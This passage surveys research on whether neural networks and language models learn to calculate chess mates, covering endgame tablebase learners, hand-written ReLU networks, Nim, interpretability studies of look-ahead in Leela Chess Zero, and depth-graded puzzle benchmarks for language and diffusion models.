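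Depth one is harder to describe because a rule has to account for every legal reply by Black. If the learner were also given the legal moves, it could represent the recursion for forced mates once and use it at all sixteen remaining depths. With only coordinates and differences, the learner needs a new description of how the pieces are arranged at each depth.

Bain's learner started with the draws and then took each depth in turn. At each depth it only had to rule out deeper positions, presumably because earlier rules would already have caught the shallower ones. Rules learned at one depth did not have to be useful at the next, so the arrangement is more like a feed-forward network, with its separate layers, than a recurrent one.

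Quinlan later obtained a complete and correct solution with another program, FOIL, which learns rules in logic. This success at describing the table doesn't show that the rules would have worked on positions FOIL had not seen. Bain and van Hoff add that programs typically found rules complex enough to suggest that the task is demanding when background knowledge is limited.

### What one accuracy figure hides

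*Classification of the Chess Endgame problem using Logistic Regression, Decision Trees* (2021) compared several methods on the king-and-rook data. A neural network did best, with 85% accuracy after 13 hours of training. The label was presumably the exact depth, since a program that always answered "won" would be right about 90% of the time if the label were only win or draw.

Naming the right depth for 85% of positions is much better than the 16% that would come from always guessing fourteen, the most common depth. But a single figure for all depths doesn't show much about where the network makes mistakes. Wins in zero to five moves make up only 4% of the data, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 96%. A network could also do well on the short wins and fail on most of the long ones, which is the pattern that matters for extrapolation.

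How the positions are divided into training and test sets matters even more. With Black's king on a1 and White's king on c1, a white rook gives checkmate from any of the six squares from a3 to a8. If a random split puts five of these positions in the training set and one in the test set, the network can solve the sixth by interpolation, using its resemblance to the other five. A random split also puts positions of every depth in the training set, so high test accuracy would not be evidence that the network could handle depths missing from its training data.

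### Neural networks on king and pawn against king

A 1996 survey found no neural networks trained on endgame databases. In *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, Haworth and Velliste (1998) trained networks on king and pawn against king, an ending White normally wins by promoting the pawn. They trained separate networks for White to move and Black to move, in each case to classify positions as wins or draws.

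Each network received 32 numbers, including the pieces' coordinates and quantities calculated from them. One calculated quantity was meant to show whether the pawn can run to the last rank before Black's king catches it. About three-quarters of White's wins with Black to move require only running the pawn, so this input nearly gives the answer in many positions. Another shows whether the kings are an even number of files and ranks apart, which often decides which king has to give way when they face each other.

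| Training positions | To move | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unseen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | White | 92–100% | 74–82% |
| 136 | Black | 92–100% | 82–90% |
| All 81,664 | White | 95% | none left to test |
| 20,643 with the pawn on the a-file | White | up to 99.8% | not tested |
| 20,346 with the pawn on the d-file | White | 97.3% | not tested |

The first two rows come from small sets of positions, some random and some borderline textbook cases. Haworth and Velliste split these sets at random into training and test halves. Always answering "win" would be right for 76.5% of all positions with White to move and 58.4% with Black to move. These baselines are only a rough guide, because the textbook cases may make the test sets harder than average. Still, the networks for White to move may have done little better than always answering "win".

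The larger experiments measure how well a network can store a table. The last network's weights took up about 79,000 bits, compared with about 131,000 for the database. The researchers suggested keeping a separate list of the positions the network got wrong. One such list, for the a-file, had 51 positions, and in 42 of them the result depends on which side is to move.

Haworth and Velliste didn't break these errors down by depth, although they had the data to do so. They measured depth in ply to conversion (promotion or mate), which is shorter than the distance to mate when the pawn promotes first. With White to move, about five in six wins convert within nine ply, and the longest take 37.

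They also defined nested sets of positions, where Cₚ contains those with White to move that White can convert within p ply. From a position in C₉, White's best move and Black's best reply lead to a position in C₇, so a player who already wins every position in C₇ only has to learn how to get there from C₉. If a player can win every position in Cₚ, adding a program that searches q ply ahead extends its wins to Cₚ₊q.

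Haworth and Velliste suggested training on the smaller sets before the larger ones, but they did not try this and presented their own positions in arbitrary order. Under the suggested order, the network would still have trained on deep positions eventually. A test of extrapolation would require stopping training at C₇ and then testing on positions outside it. Neither Bain nor Haworth and Velliste held back the deeper positions in this way.

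They left learning the depth itself for later, but proposed a way to encode it. For a win in d ply, the network's target would be

1 − ln(d + 4) / 4.

The training target is 0.60 for a win in one ply and 0.07 for a win in 37. A network that outputs a single number can give answers beyond its training range, unlike one that chooses among separate classes. But the targets for long wins are close together, with those for 35 and 37 ply only about 0.01 apart.

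### Networks written without training

If a trained network fails on deep positions, its design may be unable to represent the right moves, or training may not have found them. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* helps separate these explanations because its networks were not trained. Eduardo Garrido Merchán gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, the rules of a game and a solved example for tic-tac-toe. The model then wrote every weight of a feed-forward network that takes in a position and outputs a move.

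The networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. If x₁ to xₖ are conditions that equal 1 when true and 0 when false, then

ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

equals 1 only when all k conditions are true. Units like this can detect, for example, that a square is empty and that no piece blocks the rook's way to it. The network then scores each possible move. In the rook ending, immediate checkmate carries the largest bonus. After that come avoiding stalemate, using the rook to shrink the area open to Black's king when the rook is safe, and bringing White's king closer. The bonuses differ so much in size that lesser considerations can't outweigh a more important one.

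Garrido Merchán tested the networks against tables he had computed separately. His rook table has 223,944 positions with Black to move. Bain's data has 28,056 positions, which give the same total when mirrored and rotated copies are counted separately. The longest win in both is sixteen moves.

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with White to move | 175,168 | 144,508 |
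| Longest win | 16 moves | 10 moves |
| Network chooses a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Network mates when it has a mate in 1 | 84.9% | 100% |
| Network's move shortens the win | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Games ending in checkmate | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The last row comes from 3,000 games in each ending against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of games. The queen network never lost its queen, but in about 91% of games it reached the move limit without giving mate, although the limit was three times the length of the longest win. Its only input is the current position, and it always makes the same move in a given position, so a defender who can return to an earlier position can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

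Choosing better single moves did not necessarily improve the play. When the language model raised the bonus for giving check, the rook network found more immediate tactics but took longer to finish its games, because a check can drive Black's king the wrong way.

Other language models attempted the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote hand-derived networks that could force mate against every defence from 8.66% of the rook positions and 29.16% of the queen positions. Against one search-based defender, the same networks mated from 61.79% and 54.41% of the positions, respectively. A strong defender chooses the reply that would be best against a strong attacker, which may not be the reply this network handles worst. Testing against a single defence can therefore greatly overstate the share of positions from which a network can force mate.

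Opus 5 also wrote a second version of each network, which contained the solved table. This version looked up stored distances to mate instead of using general rules about where the pieces should go. These networks forced mate from every position, in at most sixteen moves with the rook and ten with the queen.

A feed-forward network can therefore play a sixteen-move win perfectly without calculating any of it, by looking up which available position has the shortest distance to mate at each move. A trained network that got every position in a tablebase right, including the deepest ones, might be doing the same thing. Only a test on depths missing from training can distinguish it from a network that has learned the recursion. If training excluded all entries above some depth, a network that relies on lookup would lack the information it needs for longer wins, but one that had learned the recursion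 could still work them out.

The low percentages are much weaker evidence about learning. They measure how well one set of hand-derived rules works, and Garrido Merchán does not claim that a better set is impossible. Gradient descent might find rules that no language model proposed, or store part of the table and approximate the rest, as Haworth and Velliste's networks seem to have done. The study also reports accuracy at a specific depth only for mates in 1, so it doesn't show whether the networks did steadily worse as the wins grew longer.

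Garrido Merchán attributes the failures mainly to the lack of search, citing full-sized Connect Four and Othello, where his networks lost all 1,600 games to programs that searched three or four ply ahead. The abstract describes such opponents as having the same hand-set evaluation as the networks, but in these games he gave them a separately written one, so they may have won partly because they judged positions better. Opus 5's networks for the same two games won about 27% and 33% of the time against four-ply search, but their opponents also differed from his. Searching ahead helps, but these comparisons don't isolate how much.

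### Nim, a solved game with a short rule

Nim has a short rule for telling who is winning, but no equally short rule is known for the rook ending. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule is to write the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and count the 1s in each column. The player to move loses against correct play if every column has an even number of 1s, and can win otherwise.

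In Nim, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of three. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of 1s in each column. The calculation is the same however many moves remain.

Claude Sonnet 5 turned this rule into a network for three heaps of up to seven counters. It has 4,323 weights, contains no stored table and plays correctly in all 512 positions. For two bits a and b, the expression

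ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and repeating this step gives the parity of a whole column. A short rule doesn't always make such a compact network possible, though. In Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim with two heaps, players may also take the same number from both. Its exact rule uses the golden ratio, an irrational number, and Sonnet 5 had to store a table that grows with the heaps.

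In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) studied AlphaZero-style self-play algorithms on games where both players share the same pieces. The algorithms had significant difficulty learning Nim, and the difficulty grew with the size of the board. Zhou and Riis link this difficulty to the nature of parity and the noise in self-play labels.

Whether a Nim position is lost depends on the parity of all the heaps combined, so knowing only some of them doesn't help. Suppose there are three heaps, each equally likely to have any size from zero to seven. Whatever the sizes of the first two, the chance that the position is lost is one in eight. A network that has learned to use two heaps is therefore no better at telling lost positions from won ones than a network that uses none, so training can't improve it gradually. Each extra heap adds to what the network must combine correctly before it improves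 at all. In chess, however, just counting the pieces gives a useful guess about who is winning.

Self-play also produces wrong labels, because it labels each position with the result of a game between imperfect players. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only one of the twelve possible moves wins. An untrained player will usually miss it, and if the opponent then plays well, the won position is labeled as lost. Self-play might have helped by producing some kinds of position more often than others, as a graded course does, but Zhou and Riis cite evidence that noisy labels make parity much harder for networks to learn.

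Exact labels would remove the noise, but a network would still get no credit for partial progress. The recurrent networks of 2021 learned parity from training targets that gave the parity after every bit, so they could get the first few outputs right before the later ones. A label of "won" or "lost" for a whole Nim position contains no such intermediate answers. A tablebase has the same limitation if an experimenter uses it only to label the position given to the network, but a chess tablebase also holds the result for every position on the way to mate, so the experimenter could supply those as well.

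## How far ahead chess networks look without search

As the lookup networks for the rook ending show, correct moves alone aren't enough to tell how a network found them. Researchers can learn more from the values the network computes between its input and its answer, which they have studied closely in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network.

The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. The studies described here remove the search and keep the policy network, which gives each legal move in a position a probability in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network reached a Lichess rating above 2,600 without search, and examines whether some of that strength comes from look-ahead inside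 the network.

### How one pass could include future moves

Leela's policy network is a feed-forward transformer with 15 layers that represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. In every layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares, and each head determines how much passes from one square to another. A small network then processes each square separately. The final score of a move depends only on the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

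These numbers can encode more than the current position. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives mate on h4. An early layer could record at h4 that a rook can reach that square. A later layer could compute that the rook would give mate there once the pawn has captured, and another could copy this information to g6, where it would raise the score of the knight move.

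The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can take, because a layer can use only what earlier layers produced. A mate in n is 2n − 1 plies long. If each ply took one layer, 15 layers would reach a mate in 8. If carrying the result back to the first move also took one layer per ply, the network would need 4n − 3 layers, and 15 would reach only a mate in 4. More training data would not raise these limits, but a recurrent network can get past them by running more steps at test time.

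This limits how far the network can calculate, but it can still solve deeper positions. One layer can work on many moves at once, so having more options doesn't require more layers, although everything has to fit into about 49,000 numbers. The network can also recognize a familiar pattern, such as a king trapped on its back row, and treat several plies as one. It runs again at every turn, so it can play a long win correctly without seeing the end when it starts.

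### Patching the square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues looked for puzzles that Leela was unlikely to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version doesn't. All have solutions of at least three plies. The researchers call each ply a "move", so their "3rd move" is the player's second move.

Their main method is activation patching. An activation is a number that a network computes on the way to its answer, and patching measures how much the answer depends on particular activations:

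1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the correct move no longer works. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

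The researchers chose changes that had a large effect on Leela but hardly any on the weaker network, because such changes are more likely to involve calculation than an obvious feature of the board.

In the early layers, patching the changed square had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching the square the player's piece would reach on the third ply (h4 in the example), and in the late layers, from patching the destination of the first move (g6). At layer 10 (of layers 0 to 14), patching the third-ply square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

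One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, seems to carry much of this information back to the first move. It often moves information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square. When Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

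Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a future move. The researchers found that 78 of the 360 heads have connections that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third ply was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's destination, so the network could still consider the move but not its consequences. On puzzles longer than three plies, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

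### Reading the move with a probe

Patching shows that information on a square matters, but not what the information is. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from another network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to name the destination of the third ply. If h₁ holds the activations on the first move's destination and h_y those on some other square y, the probe gives y the score

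(U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where training sets the matrices U and V and the offset c. It then converts the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe managed 15%, so the probe could not have worked out most of the answers by itself.

The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it doesn't estimate how often the network looks two plies past its own move in an ordinary game. Patching and probing together are still strong evidence that Leela represents the player's move after next and uses it, but they are weaker evidence about how it arrived at that move. If the network had learned the whole knight sacrifice as a single pattern, it could also store important information on h4 without working through the moves in order.

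### Lines of five and seven plies

Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer solutions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He sorted the puzzles by the squares where pieces land, because averaging over all of them would have hidden large differences. In the set 112, the first two plies end on the same square, so the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third ply ends elsewhere. In the set 123, all three plies end on different squares.

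For five-ply puzzles, the last three digits largely determine how much the final square matters.

| Last three plies | Example set | Effect of patching the fifth-ply square |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | strong |
| All three end on different squares | 11234 | moderate |
| Opponent moves elsewhere, then the player captures that piece | 11233 | weak |

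The same order appears on the third ply and, less clearly, on the seventh. How easily the network's look-ahead can be detected therefore depends on the kind of line as well as its length, and it is easiest to detect when the player sacrifices a piece to force a reply.

The effect also shrinks with distance. A probe predicts the fifth-ply square less accurately than the third, and for the seventh it does only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh-ply square has a small effect, which Cruz takes as a sign that the network is near its limit. His abstract describes this as looking "seven moves ahead", but he also counts in plies, so a line of seven such moves that ends in checkmate is a mate in 4.

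Part of the decline may come from how he chose the puzzles. Long puzzles are scarce, so he relaxed the filter for the 2,200 with seven plies. Leela had to give a probability of at least 50% to each of the first three plies, but not to the later ones. Some of these puzzles may continue with a move that Leela wouldn't find even after reaching the position, and a probe can't decode a move that the network doesn't represent.

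Head 12 in layer 12 also works over longer distances. In some sets it moves information from the fifth-ply square, or even the seventh, directly to the first. Information therefore doesn't always need one layer per ply to return, so the stricter of the two layer limits above may not apply. The head responds to similar patterns on plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so one set of weights can handle the same kind of exchange at several points along a line. This partly substitutes for a loop, but it happens within a single layer, so the head can't use the result of one exchange to calculate the next.

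### Choosing between two lines

A player who calculates should compare different moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela does this. Cruz found 609 three-ply puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move had a clear continuation. Patching the third-ply square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it was comparing the two continuations.

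These are alternatives for the player, however, not for the opponent. A forced mate has to work against every defence, and most of the puzzles in these studies don't test this. The filter for the original 22,500 puzzles kept only those in which the weaker network gave one reply a probability above 70%. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The studies therefore give good evidence that Leela looks ahead along a nearly forced line, but they don't show it checking several defences to the same move.

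Cruz himself says that he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network may also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which moves the same Leela network would play if it stopped at each layer. Their method, an extension of the logit lens, switches off the later layers' contributions and sends the current values to the output stage. The moves chosen before the final layer are weak but playable. In a tournament between the layers, stopping after layer 11 gave an Elo rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

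The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the line or giving checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer solves it but the final output gets it wrong. Judging from their counts, about 450 puzzles were forgotten, which is 4.5% of the total and roughly 40% of the network's failures. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks with 10 or 15 layers.

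To study forgotten puzzles in larger numbers, the researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the wider Lichess collection. They required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once it reached those positions. Nearly half of the resulting puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in 2.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
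| Number | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third ply | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the correct move at layer 13 | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the final output | 16% | 80% |

The signs of look-ahead were similar in forgotten and solved puzzles. In 86% of the testable forgotten puzzles, patching the third-ply square had more effect than nearly all patches to random squares. But the last layer lowered the correct move's probability in a typical forgotten puzzle and raised it in a typical solved one. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the favourite after the last layer's attention heads, so the small network that follows them must have caused another move to overtake it.

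### Why the last layers prefer a safe move

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, general preferences that usually help but are wrong in some positions. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution sacrifices material. In 68%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that doesn't give check or capture anything. They scored each layer's preferred moves with Stockfish's older, hand-written measures of king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favour safety over attack.

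They then tested whether this preference causes the mistakes. They found a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted layer 13's activations the opposite way. They chose the strength of the shift using half of the 10,000 puzzles, and the solve rate on the other half rose to 92.4%. With one fixed setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting also recovered 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it.

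This supports the explanation, but puzzles are a favourable test of it. Their solutions are unusually often sacrifices or checks, so a network that simply became more aggressive would find some of them without calculating better. The same push solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no finished solution to uncover. It solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set of 10,000, so aggression alone probably doesn't account for the result.

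Bad training labels are an unlikely cause. The policy network learns to predict how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. Leela's full engine, which also searches, found the first move in 54% of these puzzles after examining 8 positions and in 99% after 2,048.

### What a failed deep puzzle can mean

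A network trained on short mates might miss a mate in 4 because it cannot calculate that far. The forgotten puzzles suggest that it might also find the winning move and then discard it because the move looks reckless. An accuracy score counts both as failures, although only the first is a failure to calculate. The second could be common in chess, since long mates often begin by giving up a piece.

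However, a correct answer in a middle layer doesn't prove that the network calculated it. The lens gives the network many chances to be right, and the early layers favor captures and checks. In 98% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude preference for forcing moves would sometimes lead to the right first move by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection that carries third-ply information to the first move. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was the favourite at layer 13. Cutting the connection in head 12 of layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 30% of them. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised this to 44%, compared with 7.5% when they cut other prominent connections in the same two heads. This shows that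 many of the discarded answers depended on look-ahead. The true share may be higher than 44%, because the information can also travel by other routes.

The network's estimate of who is winning is another reason for caution. A second output, the value head, predicts the result of the game from the same final activations. On average, it gives the player a 22% chance of winning on forgotten puzzles and a 63% chance on solved ones. After the correct move, its estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 76%. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value head predicts the result of Leela's own play, which usually misses the move. That is reasonable, but it also means a forgotten solution may be a promising candidate move rather than a win the network has fully worked out.

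### Harder puzzles and unfamiliar positions

Sandmann and colleagues also divided the 10,000 puzzles by rating. At every layer they read, accuracy was lower on higher-rated puzzles. The last few layers helped most with the harder puzzles, where each one raised accuracy by up to 25 times as much as a middle layer did. This fits the idea that hard puzzles need more dependent steps. But the puzzles were grouped by rating rather than solution length, so the result doesn't show that longer solutions need more layers.

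The 10,000 puzzles come from a 2024 study by Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search. Jenner and colleagues describe the transformer as similar to Leela in design and strength, and suggest it may also have learned to look ahead. Someone would have to repeat the patching experiments on that network to confirm this, because puzzle accuracy can't show whether it looks ahead.

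Unfamiliar positions are a more direct test of whether a network calculates. Cruz wanted positions in which two different first moves each lead to mate in 2. He found none among Lichess's four million puzzles, so he composed some. Although they were fairly simple, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. In one, it chose a mate only after he changed the position to discourage rook moves.

Cruz suggests that such positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training. Their absence from Lichess is weak evidence of this, because Lichess's rule against alternative solutions would normally exclude them. Leela may also have chosen another winning move, which would be reasonable for a network trained to win games rather than to find the shortest mate. A handful of composed positions isn't enough to determine whether Leela's look-ahead fails outside familiar patterns.

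### Training on lines of every length

None of these networks trained only on shallow positions, so they provide evidence about how networks look ahead, but not about whether that ability extends to greater depths than those seen in training. Leela learned from whole games of self-play, and a search supplied the target for every position. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on their puzzles, it typically made more than 800 visits before stopping. The policy network therefore learned to predict in one pass the result of a much longer search, and its look-ahead to the fifth or seventh ply may come entirely from training on lines of that length.

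The attention head that treats plies 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 alike is the best reason to think that some of this skill could carry over to longer lines. A network that learned this operation from three-ply wins alone might apply it later in a line without training on longer wins. A researcher could test this by training a copy of Leela's design only on mates in 1 and 2, then patching the activations at the fifth-ply square in mates in 3. If the patch had an effect, that would be evidence that the network had extended its look-ahead, even if its final layers still produced the wrong move.

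## Language models tested on mates in one to five moves

Patching and probing require access to a network's internal values, but researchers who test commercial language models usually see only the answers, so they measure accuracy. In 2026 a few studies reported accuracy by length of mate. Their models either were trained on mates of every length or had unknown training data. The results therefore show how accuracy changes with depth, but not whether skill learned on short mates carries over to longer ones.

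### Mates in one and two

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 900 chess puzzles. Of these, 500 cover 20 themes, including mate in 1 and mate in 2, with 25 puzzles per theme. The other 400 cover four levels of difficulty. The models could reason in writing before answering, and only the first move of the solution counted. The table includes the average number of tokens (word fragments) each model wrote per puzzle.

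| Model | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | All 900 puzzles | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 96% | 76.7% | 12,193 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 84% | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| C1-4B | 64% | 56% | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 52% | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 44% | 64% | 38.3% | 925 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 36% | 25.6% | 3,227 |

With 25 puzzles per theme, each puzzle is worth four percentage points, and a score of 84% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 65% to 94%. Two models did 20 points better on mates in 2 than on mates in 1, but that is a difference of five puzzles and could easily be chance. There are too few puzzles to tell whether mates in 2 are harder than mates in 1 for these models. All of the models date from 2025 except C1-4B.

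C1-4B is the team's own model. It started as a Qwen model with four billion weights that solved almost none of the puzzles, and its training had four steps:

1. Stockfish computes the best line for each training puzzle.
2. Gemini 3 Flash receives this line, along with the puzzle's themes and rating, and writes a short analysis as if it were discovering the move itself.
3. The Qwen model trains on 39,609 of these analyses. It sees the position but none of the hints.
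4. The model then trains by reinforcement learning on 39,585 other puzzles, with a reward only when its final move is correct.

The finished model outperforms Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the analyses used to train it. This is possible because Gemini had the answers when it wrote them. The analyses cover mates of every length, including 2,335 mates in 3, 1,055 mates in 4 and 827 mates in 5 or more, so the result doesn't test whether the model can solve longer mates than those it was trained on.

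Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only 1.1 points when the model trained on the hardest puzzles, compared with 6.2 points with random puzzles and 7.2 points with puzzles balanced across themes. Tang and colleagues think the model's written reasoning is less reliable on hard puzzles, which limits what it can learn from a reward for the final move. Training on hard examples is therefore not always better, though these figures don't show which test puzzles improved.

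### A small network with higher scores

Two months later, a different researcher named Tang challenged this kind of result. Ethan Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million weights that does nothing but complete a chess position with a move. Its best version found the first move in 87 of 100 mates in 1 and 85 of 100 mates in 2. (The published figures, 84.7% and 82.8%, are midpoints of confidence intervals, which lie closer to 50% than the raw scores.)

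The comparison favours KinGPT in two ways. Ethan Tang accepted any KinGPT move that kept the fastest mate, whereas C1-4B had to match a single answer. KinGPT also trained on 13.4 million positions, compared with fewer than 80,000 puzzles for C1-4B. Still, KinGPT leads by 29 points on mates in 2, and the more lenient scoring is unlikely to explain much of that.

He also tested KinGPT on 300 puzzles, 100 each of mate in 1, 2 and 3, this time scoring every move of the solution. KinGPT solved 75% of the puzzles completely and found the right move in 85% of the positions. ChessGPT, a language model with three billion weights fine-tuned on chess games and writing, solved about 15% of the puzzles and found the right move in about 28% of the positions.

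These totals combine all three depths and give the most weight to the shallowest positions. A mate in 3 becomes a mate in 2 after one move by each side, and then a mate in 1 after another, so the 600 positions consist of 300 mates in 1, 200 mates in 2 and only 100 mates in 3. A network that found 95% of the mates in 1, 85% of the mates in 2 and 55% of the mates in 3 would also score 85% overall.

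Ethan Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. He reasons that if KinGPT, a tiny network that can only do chess puzzles, beats them, a good puzzle score isn't evidence that a model understands chess. This seems right, but it doesn't show that KinGPT itself only matches patterns. Leela's policy network shows that a network can look ahead without writing anything, and nobody has reported looking inside KinGPT for signs of this.

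His evidence of brittleness is mixed. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model how good its position was raised its accuracy on mates in 1 from 26.5% to 71.4%. In his tests, stating the number of moves to mate raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, which suggests the earlier gain depended on the particular puzzles or the wording of the prompt. Another version of KinGPT, trained on positions from Stockfish's games instead of puzzles, found only about 2% of the moves. But it had 54,681 training positions instead of 13 million, so its failure may be due mostly to the smaller training set rather than the type of position.

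### Mates in three and four

The clearest results by depth come from image generators rather than language models. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained networks to mark the best move in colour on a picture of the board. One generates a single image, and the other generates a short video of the predicted continuation. The researchers trained both on three million Lichess puzzles. The table gives the networks' first-move accuracy on 10,000 other puzzles.

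| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 or more | No mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | 92.4% | 87.2% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Image model | 90.4% | 85.3% | 69.6% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Number of puzzles | 853 | 944 | 313 | 90 | 7,800 |

Accuracy falls by more than 25 points between mates in 1 and mates in 4 or more, so deeper positions are harder for the model. Because the training puzzles included mates of every length, this drop doesn't show that training on short mates fails to transfer to longer ones. Testing for transfer would also require a model trained only on short mates.

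Depth may not be the only reason the models do worse on longer mates. Fewer than 2% of Lichess's checkmate puzzles need four moves or more, so the models were probably trained on far fewer of them. With equal numbers at every depth, performance might fall less steeply.

When Razlighi and colleagues required every move of the solution, accuracy fell much more steeply. The video model solved 92% of one-move puzzles, 49% of two-move puzzles, 26% of three-move puzzles and 12% of longer ones. Its first-move accuracy was about 57% on both three-move and longer puzzles, so the further drop between them comes from having more moves to get right.

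They also graded the puzzles by how deep Stockfish had to search before it preferred the right move. The video model found 69% of the moves that Stockfish chose at depth 1, 48% of those that took depth 2 or 3, and 45% of those that took depth 10 to 30. A network that worked forward one ply at a time should have kept getting worse as depth increased. The video model seems to find many of the deep moves another way, such as by recognising the sort of sacrifice that usually works. However, Stockfish's depth-1 search already follows captures until the position is quiet, so this scale doesn't count plies exactly.

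### Memorization of public puzzles

Lichess publishes its puzzles with their solutions, so a language model trained on web pages may have seen some of the answers. The first move of a mate in five is no harder to remember than that of a mate in one, so memorization would tend to reduce the drop in accuracy as mates get longer and make a model look better at long mates than it is.

The most direct remedy is to write new puzzles, as Epoch AI did for *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions that appear in no other source. A program plays six random moves for each side, continues the game with Stockfish at a randomly chosen strength, and keeps positions where the player missed the single best move. It discards those where the answer is an obvious capture. Five human players rated 1,700 to 2,400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. The four who recorded their times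 averaged two to seven minutes per puzzle.

No frontier model had reached 40% on the benchmark when Epoch AI published it in December 2025, although GPT-5 solved 77% of the puzzles in the C1 study. Memorization and the removal of obvious captures may each explain some of that gap. The 40% figure is too old to describe current models, and the benchmark doesn't sort its positions by mate length.

Razlighi and colleagues instead measured how accurate memory alone would be. For each test puzzle, they found the most similar training position and copied its move. This was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a single answer from the image model. On puzzles that differed from every training position on at least 13 squares, copying was right 8.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the model.

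They then removed or shifted one piece in each test puzzle. When the best move stayed the same, the image model kept its choice in 82% of cases. When the best move changed, it kept its old choice in 35% of cases and found the new best move in 40%. Copying behaved almost the same in both situations. This is strong evidence that the image model's answers depend on the current position rather than a remembered solution, though a learned rule of thumb could also react to a moved piece.

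Commercial language models did badly on a related check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation should make no difference, because only pawns have a fixed direction of movement. Some of the original positions allowed castling, so the team used Stockfish to confirm that the evaluations in each pair were nearly equal. Each model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal.

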